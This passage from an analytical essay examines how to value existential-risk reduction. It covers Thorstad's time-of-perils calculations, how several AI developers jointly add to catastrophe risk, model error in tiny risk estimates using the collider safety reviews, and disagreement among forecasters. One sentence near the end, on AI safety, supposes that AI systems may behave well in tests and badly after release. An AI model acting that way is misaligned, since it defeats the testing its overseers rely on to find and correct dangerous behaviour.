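These differences can decide whether a real programme looks worthwhile. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion on biosecurity, assuming that the money cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% and that humanity would otherwise last a million years. One of their three ways of estimating the risk gave a cost of $18 to $50. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that they left out every other danger. If the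 spending lowers biological risk in every future century, he puts the cost at $7,100 to $20,000 when the total risk is 20% per century, and still at $18 to $50 when it is 1%. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000 at 20% total risk and $1,800 to $5,000 at 1%. Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 for the best global health charities.

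The pattern is stronger if later centuries are worth more than this one. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, *High risk, low reward* gives *fv*/*r* as the value of cutting this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f*. Cutting the risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5*v* at a risk of 20% and 50*v* at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the time, the figures are 4.5*v* and about 50,000*v*. Even a lasting reduction is worth little when risk is high. If every century has the same value, as originally assumed, lowering a 20% risk by a tenth in *every* future century is worth only five ninths of a century.

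### If the danger is temporary

All this assumes that the risk stays constant, which most people who think the risk is high deny. On their view, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has recently acquired the means to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control them, but if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall and stay low.

Suppose the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries, including this one, and a much lower figure *l* afterwards. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* saves humanity with probability *fr*. Humanity must then survive the other *N* − 1 perilous centuries, with probability (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), to reach a safer era worth *v*(1 − *l*)/*l*. The project is worth the product of these three quantities, plus at most *fv* from the perilous centuries themselves. With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards,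 cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under a constant 20% risk.

The table gives Thorstad's figures for the same cut, in multiples of *v*, when the risk is 20% in each perilous century.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
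| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. Both can expect long and happy lives if they survive. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

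A higher baseline risk can strengthen the case for safety work, up to a point. The main term in the calculation contains *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), which is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. If the perils last two centuries, a given relative cut becomes more valuable as the risk rises to 50%, and less valuable beyond that. If they last ten centuries, the peak is at 10%. But an absolute cut is always less valuable at a higher *r*, unless this century is the only perilous one.

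The hypothesis produces the large numbers only under strong assumptions. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, lists four: that the risk is very high now, perhaps 10 to 20% this century; that it will fall sharply within a few centuries; that it will fall by a factor of perhaps ten thousand or a hundred thousand; and that it will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years. A moderate fall in risk would not be enough to produce those numbers.

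*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting such a fall. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped. Thorstad finds that this lacks detail and tests one version of it, in which nations unite and begin to care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. He argues that uniting would make survival at most twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's people, which is far less than the hypothesis requires.

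Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety until the risk dwindles. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Ord and others have argued against developing ways to deflect asteroids, because somebody could use them to send an asteroid towards Earth.

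The remaining argument is that settling other planets would keep a single disaster from killing everyone. That would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the combined natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his total of one in six. A few colonists on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

These objections are fair, but the paper sets aside the argument that many people concerned about AI would make first. An advanced AI that does what people want might end the time of perils, for instance by managing every other danger. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote and says it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. Whatever its merits, it would explain both why the risk is high now and why it might fall quickly. The other three arguments don't easily explain both together.

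*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Arvo Muñoz Morán of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers many more patterns of risk. One example is a project that lowers extinction risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. Its value depends far more on what happens after the danger than on the size of the danger. If the risk and the value of each year stay constant, the project is worth about four hours of the world as it was in 2023. If there is a time of perils, it is worth about three days. If, in addition, value grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space, it is worth about 55,000 years. A second perilous period would reduce the time-of-perils figures by only about a fifth.

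The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says that a 1% credence that the perils will end is enough if the stakes are high enough. The arithmetic supports him under the most favourable assumptions in the table. Someone who gives a 1% chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 99% chance to a constant 20% risk, should value the project at about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times its value under constant risk alone.

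Thorstad answers that 1% is generous for four bold claims taken together, and that anybody can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. He imagines a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and would give it a probability below 1 in 10^100. Chappell replied in the comments that the time of perils hypothesis is far more credible than the carols, and that the original paper had called the case for it only "inconclusive". Chappell seems right that an inconclusive case doesn't justify a negligible probability. On the figures above, a credence of about 1 in 1,600 in the hypothesis is enough to double the value of the project, so dismissing it takes more than showing that it is unproven. But Thorstad is right that the 1% needs a defence too, and the result depends heavily on it.

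Another reply doesn't require the risk to fall. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that nobody knows the long-run risk, even if it is constant. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% per year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. If the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity can expect to last either 1,000 or 10,000 years, an average of 5,500. A single constant risk with the same expected lifetime would be about 0.018% per year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, because the lower-risk possibility contains nearly all the expected future.

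The same effect is even stronger in Thorstad's own examples. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, and a project would cut this century's risk by 0.05 percentage points in either case. The project is worth 0.0025*v* in the first case and 0.5*v* in the second, or about 0.25*v* on average. Someone who first averaged the two risks, to get about 10%, would value it at 0.005*v*, which is about fifty times too low. This reply doesn't apply if the project cuts the risk by the same fraction *f* in both cases, because it is then worth *fv* in both and the uncertainty makes no difference.

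### Several causes of the same catastrophe

A catastrophe is overdetermined if it would still happen with one of its causes removed. If three people each put a fatal dose of poison in the same glass, each can truthfully say the victim would have died anyway. Some AI developers are in a similar position, because if one company stops work on a dangerous system, its rivals may still finish theirs.

Some developers excuse the risk they add by pointing to the risk others pose. One critic of this reasoning began with a rough estimate that, with three to ten leading developers, each should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. A commenter replied with an example in which one developer's contribution is far smaller. In this example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence. Each has only a 10% chance of making it safe, and the first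 system decides everyone's fate because a safe one would prevent later dangerous ones.

With three developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The system is unsafe nine times in ten, so the risk of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers, the risk is 86.4%.

| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds a superintelligence | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer to join |
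|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Each of the three can make the same calculation about itself, taking the other two as given. Their separate contributions add up to 8.64 points, but if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89.28 points. The marginal effect of one developer correctly measures how much the risk would fall if that developer alone withdrew, but it doesn't measure how much risk the three create together.

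Overdetermination makes little difference when the risk of catastrophe is low. If each of three developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97% with all three and 1.99% with two. The third would add 0.98 points, about a third of the total. Similarly, a laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic next month adds 0.99 points if another laboratory poses the same independent risk, and a full point if the other poses none. So nobody can consistently excuse the same research both because catastrophe is very unlikely and because it would happen anyway.

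A developer may say that it is in the race to improve the odds. In the example, if the third developer had a 30% chance of making its system safe, its presence would lower the risk from 86.4% to about 82.7%, because it would sometimes beat a more dangerous rival. If its chance were about 19%, its presence would leave the risk unchanged. To justify joining on these grounds, a developer in this example would have to be nearly twice as likely as its rivals to build a safe system, and every developer has an interest in believing that it is.

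### "We are doomed anyway"

The third developer might go further and argue that its own contribution is harmless because catastrophe is nearly certain. This mirrors the argument from a near-zero baseline, and it is partly true. Under the new-route rule, a new danger does only a hundredth as much harm at a baseline of 99% as in a perfectly safe world.

But a hundredth of the harm can still be enormous. In the example with three developers, the last one adds 2.88 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 230 million deaths on average. If that developer withdrew, the chance of survival would rise from 10.7% to 13.6%, an increase of more than a quarter.

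A claim that humanity is doomed also needs to specify when. In Thorstad's simple model, extinction is certain in the long run at any constant risk above zero. The forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* notes that even a risk of 0.001% per thousand years would leave only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. Reducing this century's risk still has value in the model because it delays extinction on average. At a constant risk of 20% per century, a project that adds ten percentage points to this century's risk shortens humanity's expected future by half a century.

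The excuse is weaker still if the developer can influence its rivals, because it has assumed that they will carry on whatever it does. If its withdrawal had even a 10% chance of persuading both rivals to stop, withdrawing would lower the risk by about 11.5 points on average instead of 2.88. Its presence may also make its rivals hurry. If competition from a third developer reduced everyone's chance of building a safe system from 10% to 5%, the risk would be 94.2%, and that developer would have added nearly 8 points. These figures are invented, and a small company may have no influence on anyone. But a company that lobbies governments, signs joint statements and watches its competitors closely can't claim that its rivals would behave the same way without it.

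The excuse is harder to rebut when risks are correlated, and in one respect correlation supports it. Suppose the developers all depend on the same scientific breakthrough, so that either all of them can build a superintelligence or none can. With an 80% chance of the breakthrough, the risk is 72% whether there is one developer or three. But correlation does change the value of working on the shared cause. In the original example, doubling one developer's chance of making its system safe, from 10% to 20%, lowers the risk by about 3.3 points. A safety method that doubled that chance for all three would lower the risk by 9.9 points. People who think the developers will succeed or fail together therefore have less reason to care which companies are in the race, and more reason to fund research that every company can use.

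The excuse also depends on being very sure. Suppose someone is 90% confident that catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does, and otherwise sees a 50% chance of avoiding it. Their overall risk is 95%. A new danger with a 10% chance of killing everyone would add half a percentage point, all from cases where catastrophe wasn't already certain. Rounding 95% up to "doomed" ignores that half point, which amounts to 40 million deaths on average. At an overall risk of 99.9%, the added harm would be fifty times smaller, but few people who say "we are doomed" could explain what evidence supports 99.9% rather than 95%.

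The same reasoning limits what pessimists can claim for their own safety work. Some believe the outcome is already settled by facts they don't know, such as how readily governments would respond to a public alarm. Their work could still matter, since they may be in a world where the outcome is close. But if they put the chance of a close outcome at 1 in a million, their work can't lower the risk by more than 1 in a million, and they have to compare that with the lives they could save by buying bed nets against malaria.

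## Whether an estimate near zero can be trusted

Premise (1) is that the baseline risk is near zero. Whoever made that estimate, by calculation or judgement, could be wrong. For example, a commenter on the forum post *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0* guesses that the chance of human extinction over the next year is 1 in 100 million. Accepting a figure that low requires extreme confidence in the reasons behind it, and such confidence is seldom justified.

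### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report on a risk gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The report supplies P(X|A), the probability of X given A. A decision-maker needs P(X), which also covers the case where the argument is unsound, or "not A":

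P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. There is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, but if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under 1 in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1 in a million. The overall risk is therefore just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe then happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the report's argument was flawed.

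Calling a catastrophe impossible in a report sets P(X|A), its probability if the argument is sound, to zero. That leaves the second term, the probability that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens anyway. This term matters much less when the calculated risk is large, so the same doubts about the argument would leave a calculated risk of 10% at almost exactly 10%.

The 1987 stock market crash shows that a tiny calculated probability can be wrong. Many financial models assume that price changes follow a normal distribution. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* cites Nassim Taleb's point that, under this assumption, a fall as large as Black Monday's, at 20 standard deviations, should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. Since the crash did happen, the sensible conclusion is that the assumption was wrong.

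To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collect error rates from several fields. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals give the wrong dose in roughly 1 to 2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Audits of spreadsheets find error rates of around 88%.

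These are rough guides to the reliability of a risk assessment. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate may be higher. But most of the mistakes in Nature were rounding or copying errors, which seldom overturn a conclusion. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) misstated one of the risk figures it criticised, giving a value that was off by a factor of two. Kent corrected the figure in 2015, and the correction didn't affect his argument. In the formula, the chance of a flaw should include only mistakes large enough to overturn the conclusion that the risk is near zero.

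Such a mistake could lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each of these three ways, it has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of failing overall.

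### The collider as a test case

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator that the CERN laboratory built in a 27-kilometre tunnel beneath the border of France and Switzerland. Before it started running in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. This risk is a marginal effect, because it comes from running the machine. But a marginal effect calculated from a theory can be wrong for the same reasons as a baseline.

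Physicists had already faced these questions over an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. Their main evidence was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The first version of the Brookhaven safety study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used this evidence to derive several upper limits on the risk. The weakest limit was about 1 in 10,000 over the machine's ten-year life, and the review said this still left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists removed that phrase after Kent objected.

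Kent later suggested how they might have misread their own result. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about one dangerous strangelet, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−1), or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

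Kent also stresses that the Moon's survival gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. It is compatible with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current theory implies. The Brookhaven physicists thought the theoretical case was enough by itself to exclude any danger.

A second group, led by Arnon Dar, used the rate at which stars explode to derive a limit of 1 in 50 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, that limit still allows for up to 120 deaths on average. In a blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord objected that such figures assume the truth of the physics that the LHC was built to test. Ord and colleagues later counted around 30 steps in the Dar group's argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the calculated risk.

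Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument from survival. Only people whose planet has survived can look back at its history, so they will find a record of survival however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this effect and still obtained an upper limit on the risk of 1 in a trillion per year.

In CERN's June 2008 safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculate that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth have already been equivalent to about 100,000 LHC research programmes, and those across the visible universe to about 10^31. This argument also had a gap, because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one created by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay.

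Ellis and colleagues answer this in stages. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists widely accept but have never observed. If the black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the fast ones made by cosmic rays and would now contain billions of them. If they were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth, would have stopped them. Any that could threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see such stars. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) provides the calculations for this last stage.

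Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each stage covers cases in which the previous one fails. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But Kent had warned, in discussing RHIC, that evidence from nature can't be fully independent of theory, because physicists need theory to interpret it. If the second argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed when the first is flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

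Physicists also have to repeat the work for each new machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) examines a possible future collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. By its calculations, in theories with six dimensions, a white dwarf would catch at least one black hole only if a quantity that sets the strength of gravity is below about 7.3 TeV (a unit of energy). Above that value, the survival of white dwarfs is no evidence that the collider would be safe.

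Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on both 2008 studies, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40 at an Oxford conference. That could be a reasonable figure for P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is sound, but not for P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, because the chance that the argument contains an undetected mistake is much larger.

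Ord and colleagues asked how low the risk from the LHC would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 deaths on average for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown this, and called for further analysis by a group including people from outside physics. A correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, a report on the Oxford conference, gives Ord's own estimate of the risk as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

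The upper end of that range, 1 in 10,000, is hard to defend. If the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, that figure requires a 10% chance that the Earth would be destroyed if the argument were flawed. Physicists had already found two gaps in the arguments from cosmic rays, and both times they closed the gap and still found no danger. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that a safety argument can easily be flawed even when the experiment is safe. The LHC has since run without disaster, but this is weak evidence, because even with a 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance of no disaster would be 99.99%.

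Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, explains that lawsuits against the collider failed on jurisdiction before any judge could rule on the danger. He proposes that judges who can't assess the physics should look for signs of a defective theory, faulty work, credulity or bias. In effect, he is asking them to estimate P(A) from those signs.

### How dangerous a flaw would be

The example of 1 in a billion depends heavily on the risk given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues set at 1 in 1,000 for illustration. A critic could say that this risk is far smaller, since a mistake in the argument for an experiment's safety doesn't make the experiment dangerous. The table keeps the calculated risk at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

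| Risk if the argument is flawed | Risk added by the possibility of a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,001 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 1.01 in a billion |

If the risk given a flaw is 1 in 100 million, the possibility of a flaw raises the report's estimate by only about 1%. This objection is correct, and it means that the fact that scientists make mistakes is not enough to raise an estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. But the formula still holds, and anyone who relies on the original figure would also have to show that the risk given a flaw is, in this case, well below 1 in a million.

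We can sensibly estimate the risk of catastrophe if a safety argument is flawed by asking how likely the catastrophe would seem to someone who had never heard the argument. If an engineer's proof that a bridge is safe contains an error, the bridge is probably still safe, because most bridges are. Nobody has a comparable record for machines that reach new energies, and Ord and colleagues say that few people would claim to know the risk if the LHC's safety argument were flawed. A critic can offer reasons for a low figure, such as the number of speculative assumptions a disaster would require. Those reasons could also be wrong, but a second good argument still lowers the overall risk estimate if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

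The same test applies to the commenter's estimate of a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction next year. If the reasoning behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the estimate is roughly right only if the risk in that case is no more than about 1 in 100,000. A long geological record helps support a figure that low for natural disasters like asteroids, but the figure is much harder to defend for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Someone who lost confidence in their argument that the risk is tiny would have to take those claims more seriously.

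Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of 1 in a million is right. The average is about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

### A floor under every absurd hazard

Reason reports that Mangano objected to Ord at the Oxford conference: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." If an argument always has some chance of being flawed, it seems nobody can give a very low probability to anything, including the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord replied that his analysis applied only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, but he couldn't think of another example when the reporter asked for one.

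That reply doesn't answer the objection, because somebody could claim that a pencil threatens humanity's existence. A better reply uses the formula. The floor is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw doesn't imply a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The belief that pencils are harmless doesn't depend on a 30-step proof, so if somebody produced one and it turned out to be wrong, pencils would seem as harmless as before. The risk given a flaw is therefore tiny, and so is the floor.

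The world's survival also limits how high such floors can be. If each of ten million new products and experiments a year had an independent 1 in a million chance of ending the world, we should expect ten world-ending events a year. The average risk must be far lower than 1 in a million, even with some allowance for the fact that only survivors can observe this.

Ord and colleagues give a different reply, about the decision rather than the probability. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that the world would end because somebody did *not* drop it. The two risks cancel, so dropping the pencil has no marginal effect. The LHC differs because physicists had described specific, if far-fetched, ways in which running it could cause a disaster, and nobody had described comparable ways in which leaving it off could. Anyone who argues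 that the collider might lead to a discovery that saves humanity has to estimate that chance too.

The objection defeats the careless use of model error to give every strange hazard the same minimum probability. But it doesn't help someone who relies on a single complicated argument to conclude that a particular risk is tiny.

### Errors that make an estimate too high

A mistake could also have made the calculated risk too high, so that the true figure is 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a billion. It still makes sense to correct only upward, because an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion but can rise by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 million, 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. The lowest and highest figures each differ from the middle one by a factor of 100, yet the average is about 34 in a million.

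*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, explains why doubt about a model should move us back towards what we believed before we saw it. If a statistical model gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election, we should be less confident than that, because programmers leave serious bugs in software more often than one time in a billion. Discovering a bug would move us back towards our earlier estimate, perhaps 50%, and would give us no reason to move closer to certainty.

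In a fair lottery with a billion players, by contrast, Bob's chance of winning is 1 in a billion before anyone makes a complicated argument. The lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to suspect that someone rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so doubt about how the lottery works doesn't change his chance. Whether to trust an estimate this small depends on whether an argument was needed to make it so small, not on its size.

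Some published figures are too high. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists investigated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. An interviewer later reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had been willing to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was no more than 3 in a million. Calculations had reportedly put it slightly lower. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe replied that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large". Upper limits based on cautious assumptions, like those for RHIC, are also likely to exceed the best estimate. Adding a large allowance for model error to such a limit counts some of the same doubts twice.

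An argument that catastrophe is nearly certain may also be flawed, and allowing for that possibility lowers the estimated risk, as it did for the excuse that "we are doomed anyway".

### What a forecasting record can show

People normally test probability estimates by checking whether they are well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain. Goodwin and Wright point out that this check fails for rare events, because hardly any of them happen.

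Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 independent disasters a 1 in a million chance, and none of them happens. If the true chance of each were 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in a million, we would need about three million such forecasts with no disasters. A good record on elections and wars, which forecasting tournaments usually cover, is some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show that the forecaster can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

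A broader doubt is that intuitive probabilities may be off by a whole percentage point, which would make an estimate of 1 in a million hardly different from 1%. This can't be true of all small probabilities. Goodwin and Wright note that the chance of a set of numbers being drawn in the British national lottery was known to be exactly 1 in 13,983,816, because everyone knew how the draw worked. Other cases fall between lotteries and pure guesses because they have useful base rates. For example, a family deciding whether an odd symptom justifies hours in a crowded emergency department might go if the chance of something serious is 2% but stay at home if it is 0.5%. Medical statistics can sometimes help them tell which is closer.

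The claim is more plausible for an unprecedented catastrophe, where we have neither a known mechanism like the lottery's nor a useful base rate. People also tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember or imagine an example, so they may treat something that has never happened as having almost no chance. But we can't routinely correct for an error of one percentage point. If someone listed 1,000 independent ways for the world to end this year, and we added even half a point to the probability of each, the world would have less than a 1% chance of reaching next year. Errors in such guesses are better treated as factors. An estimate of one in a million may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is enough to change many decisions.

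So the claim undermines confident statements that the baseline is 1 in a million, but it doesn't show that the baseline is 1%. It also applies to alarming guesses, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% on intuition alone may be unable to rule out a figure near zero.

Analysts can still test parts of an estimate. For instance, a model of catastrophic pandemics may also predict how often smaller outbreaks occur, which analysts can check. Ord and colleagues recommend such tests where possible. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and a separate team try to prove the danger real. They think such methods could often make errors less likely by several orders of magnitude.

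### Whether the research would still help

Suppose that allowing for model error raises an estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. Research on the danger becomes a thousand times as valuable only if it would still work in the cases where the reassuring argument is wrong, because nearly all the added risk is in those cases.

Let *b* be the amount by which a project would cut the risk if the argument is sound, and *c* the amount if it is flawed. The total reduction is P(A)*b* + P(not A)*c*. In the example from Ord and colleagues, a project that halves the risk in both cases lowers the total by about 1 in 2 million. A project that halves it only when the argument is sound lowers the total by about 1 in 2 billion. Accounting for model error makes the estimated overall risk a thousand times as high but does not increase the benefit of the second project.

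For example, suppose astronomers think an impact from space is very unlikely because they have tracked nearly all the large asteroids near the Earth. If they are wrong, they have probably missed something, such as a comet from the outer solar system. Preparing to deflect one of the tracked asteroids wouldn't help with the comet, but a reserve of food might.

The early tests that Ellis and colleagues expected at the LHC meet the condition better. The argument against strangelets relied on a model in which collisions between heavy nuclei behave like a very hot furnace, where a strangelet is about as likely to form as an ice cube. Ellis and colleagues said that the first thousand such collisions would be enough for an initial check, which could reveal a flaw in the argument everyone was relying on. But the check would have prevented a disaster only if the operators were ready to stop after an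 unexpected result and the first thousand collisions didn't cause the disaster themselves.

A similar problem can arise in AI safety. Someone may believe that catastrophe is very unlikely because engineers will notice dangerous behaviour during testing and correct it. If that belief is wrong, it may be because some systems behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Better tests of the same kind would then do little, but limits on what a system can do after release might still help.

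Research that creates a danger doesn't have to satisfy this condition. If the safety argument for an experiment is wrong, the experiment can cause harm without anything else having to work. Not running the experiment removes that danger whichever theory is true. Model error is therefore a more direct reason to avoid risky research than to do protective research.

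## Combining forecasts that disagree about the baseline

One reason to distrust an estimate near zero is that the argument behind it may be flawed. Another is that well-informed people who know the argument still give estimates hundreds of times higher. Anyone deciding about research then has several baselines to combine, and the method they choose can change the expected benefit of the research by a factor of a thousand.

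### How far informed people differ

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with about 170 participants. Roughly half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts online with people of their own type, and then debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. The organisers offered money for persuading others.

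The table gives some of the median forecasts for the period to 2100. Those for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for nuclear war from the readers' discussion beneath it. The figures for natural pathogens come from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
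|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% |

The Institute found that the two groups' forecasts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. A small gap in percentage points can still be large in relative terms. The groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from nuclear war differ by less than half a percentage point, but the experts' estimate is more than seven times the superforecasters'.

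People also disagree about which dangers are the largest. One reader of the announcement noticed that the superforecasters considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Toby Ord, by contrast, had estimated the existential risk from nuclear war at about a thirtieth of the risk from engineered pathogens. Existential risk includes more than extinction, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the opposite rankings.

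Participants who estimated a high risk from AI tended to estimate high risks from pandemics and nuclear war too. These subjects have little evidence in common, so the pattern suggests that people applied a general sense of how fragile the world is to every question.

The experts were also an unusual sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The median expert forecast is therefore weak evidence of what biologists or computer scientists in general believe.

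### Why discussion did not close the gap

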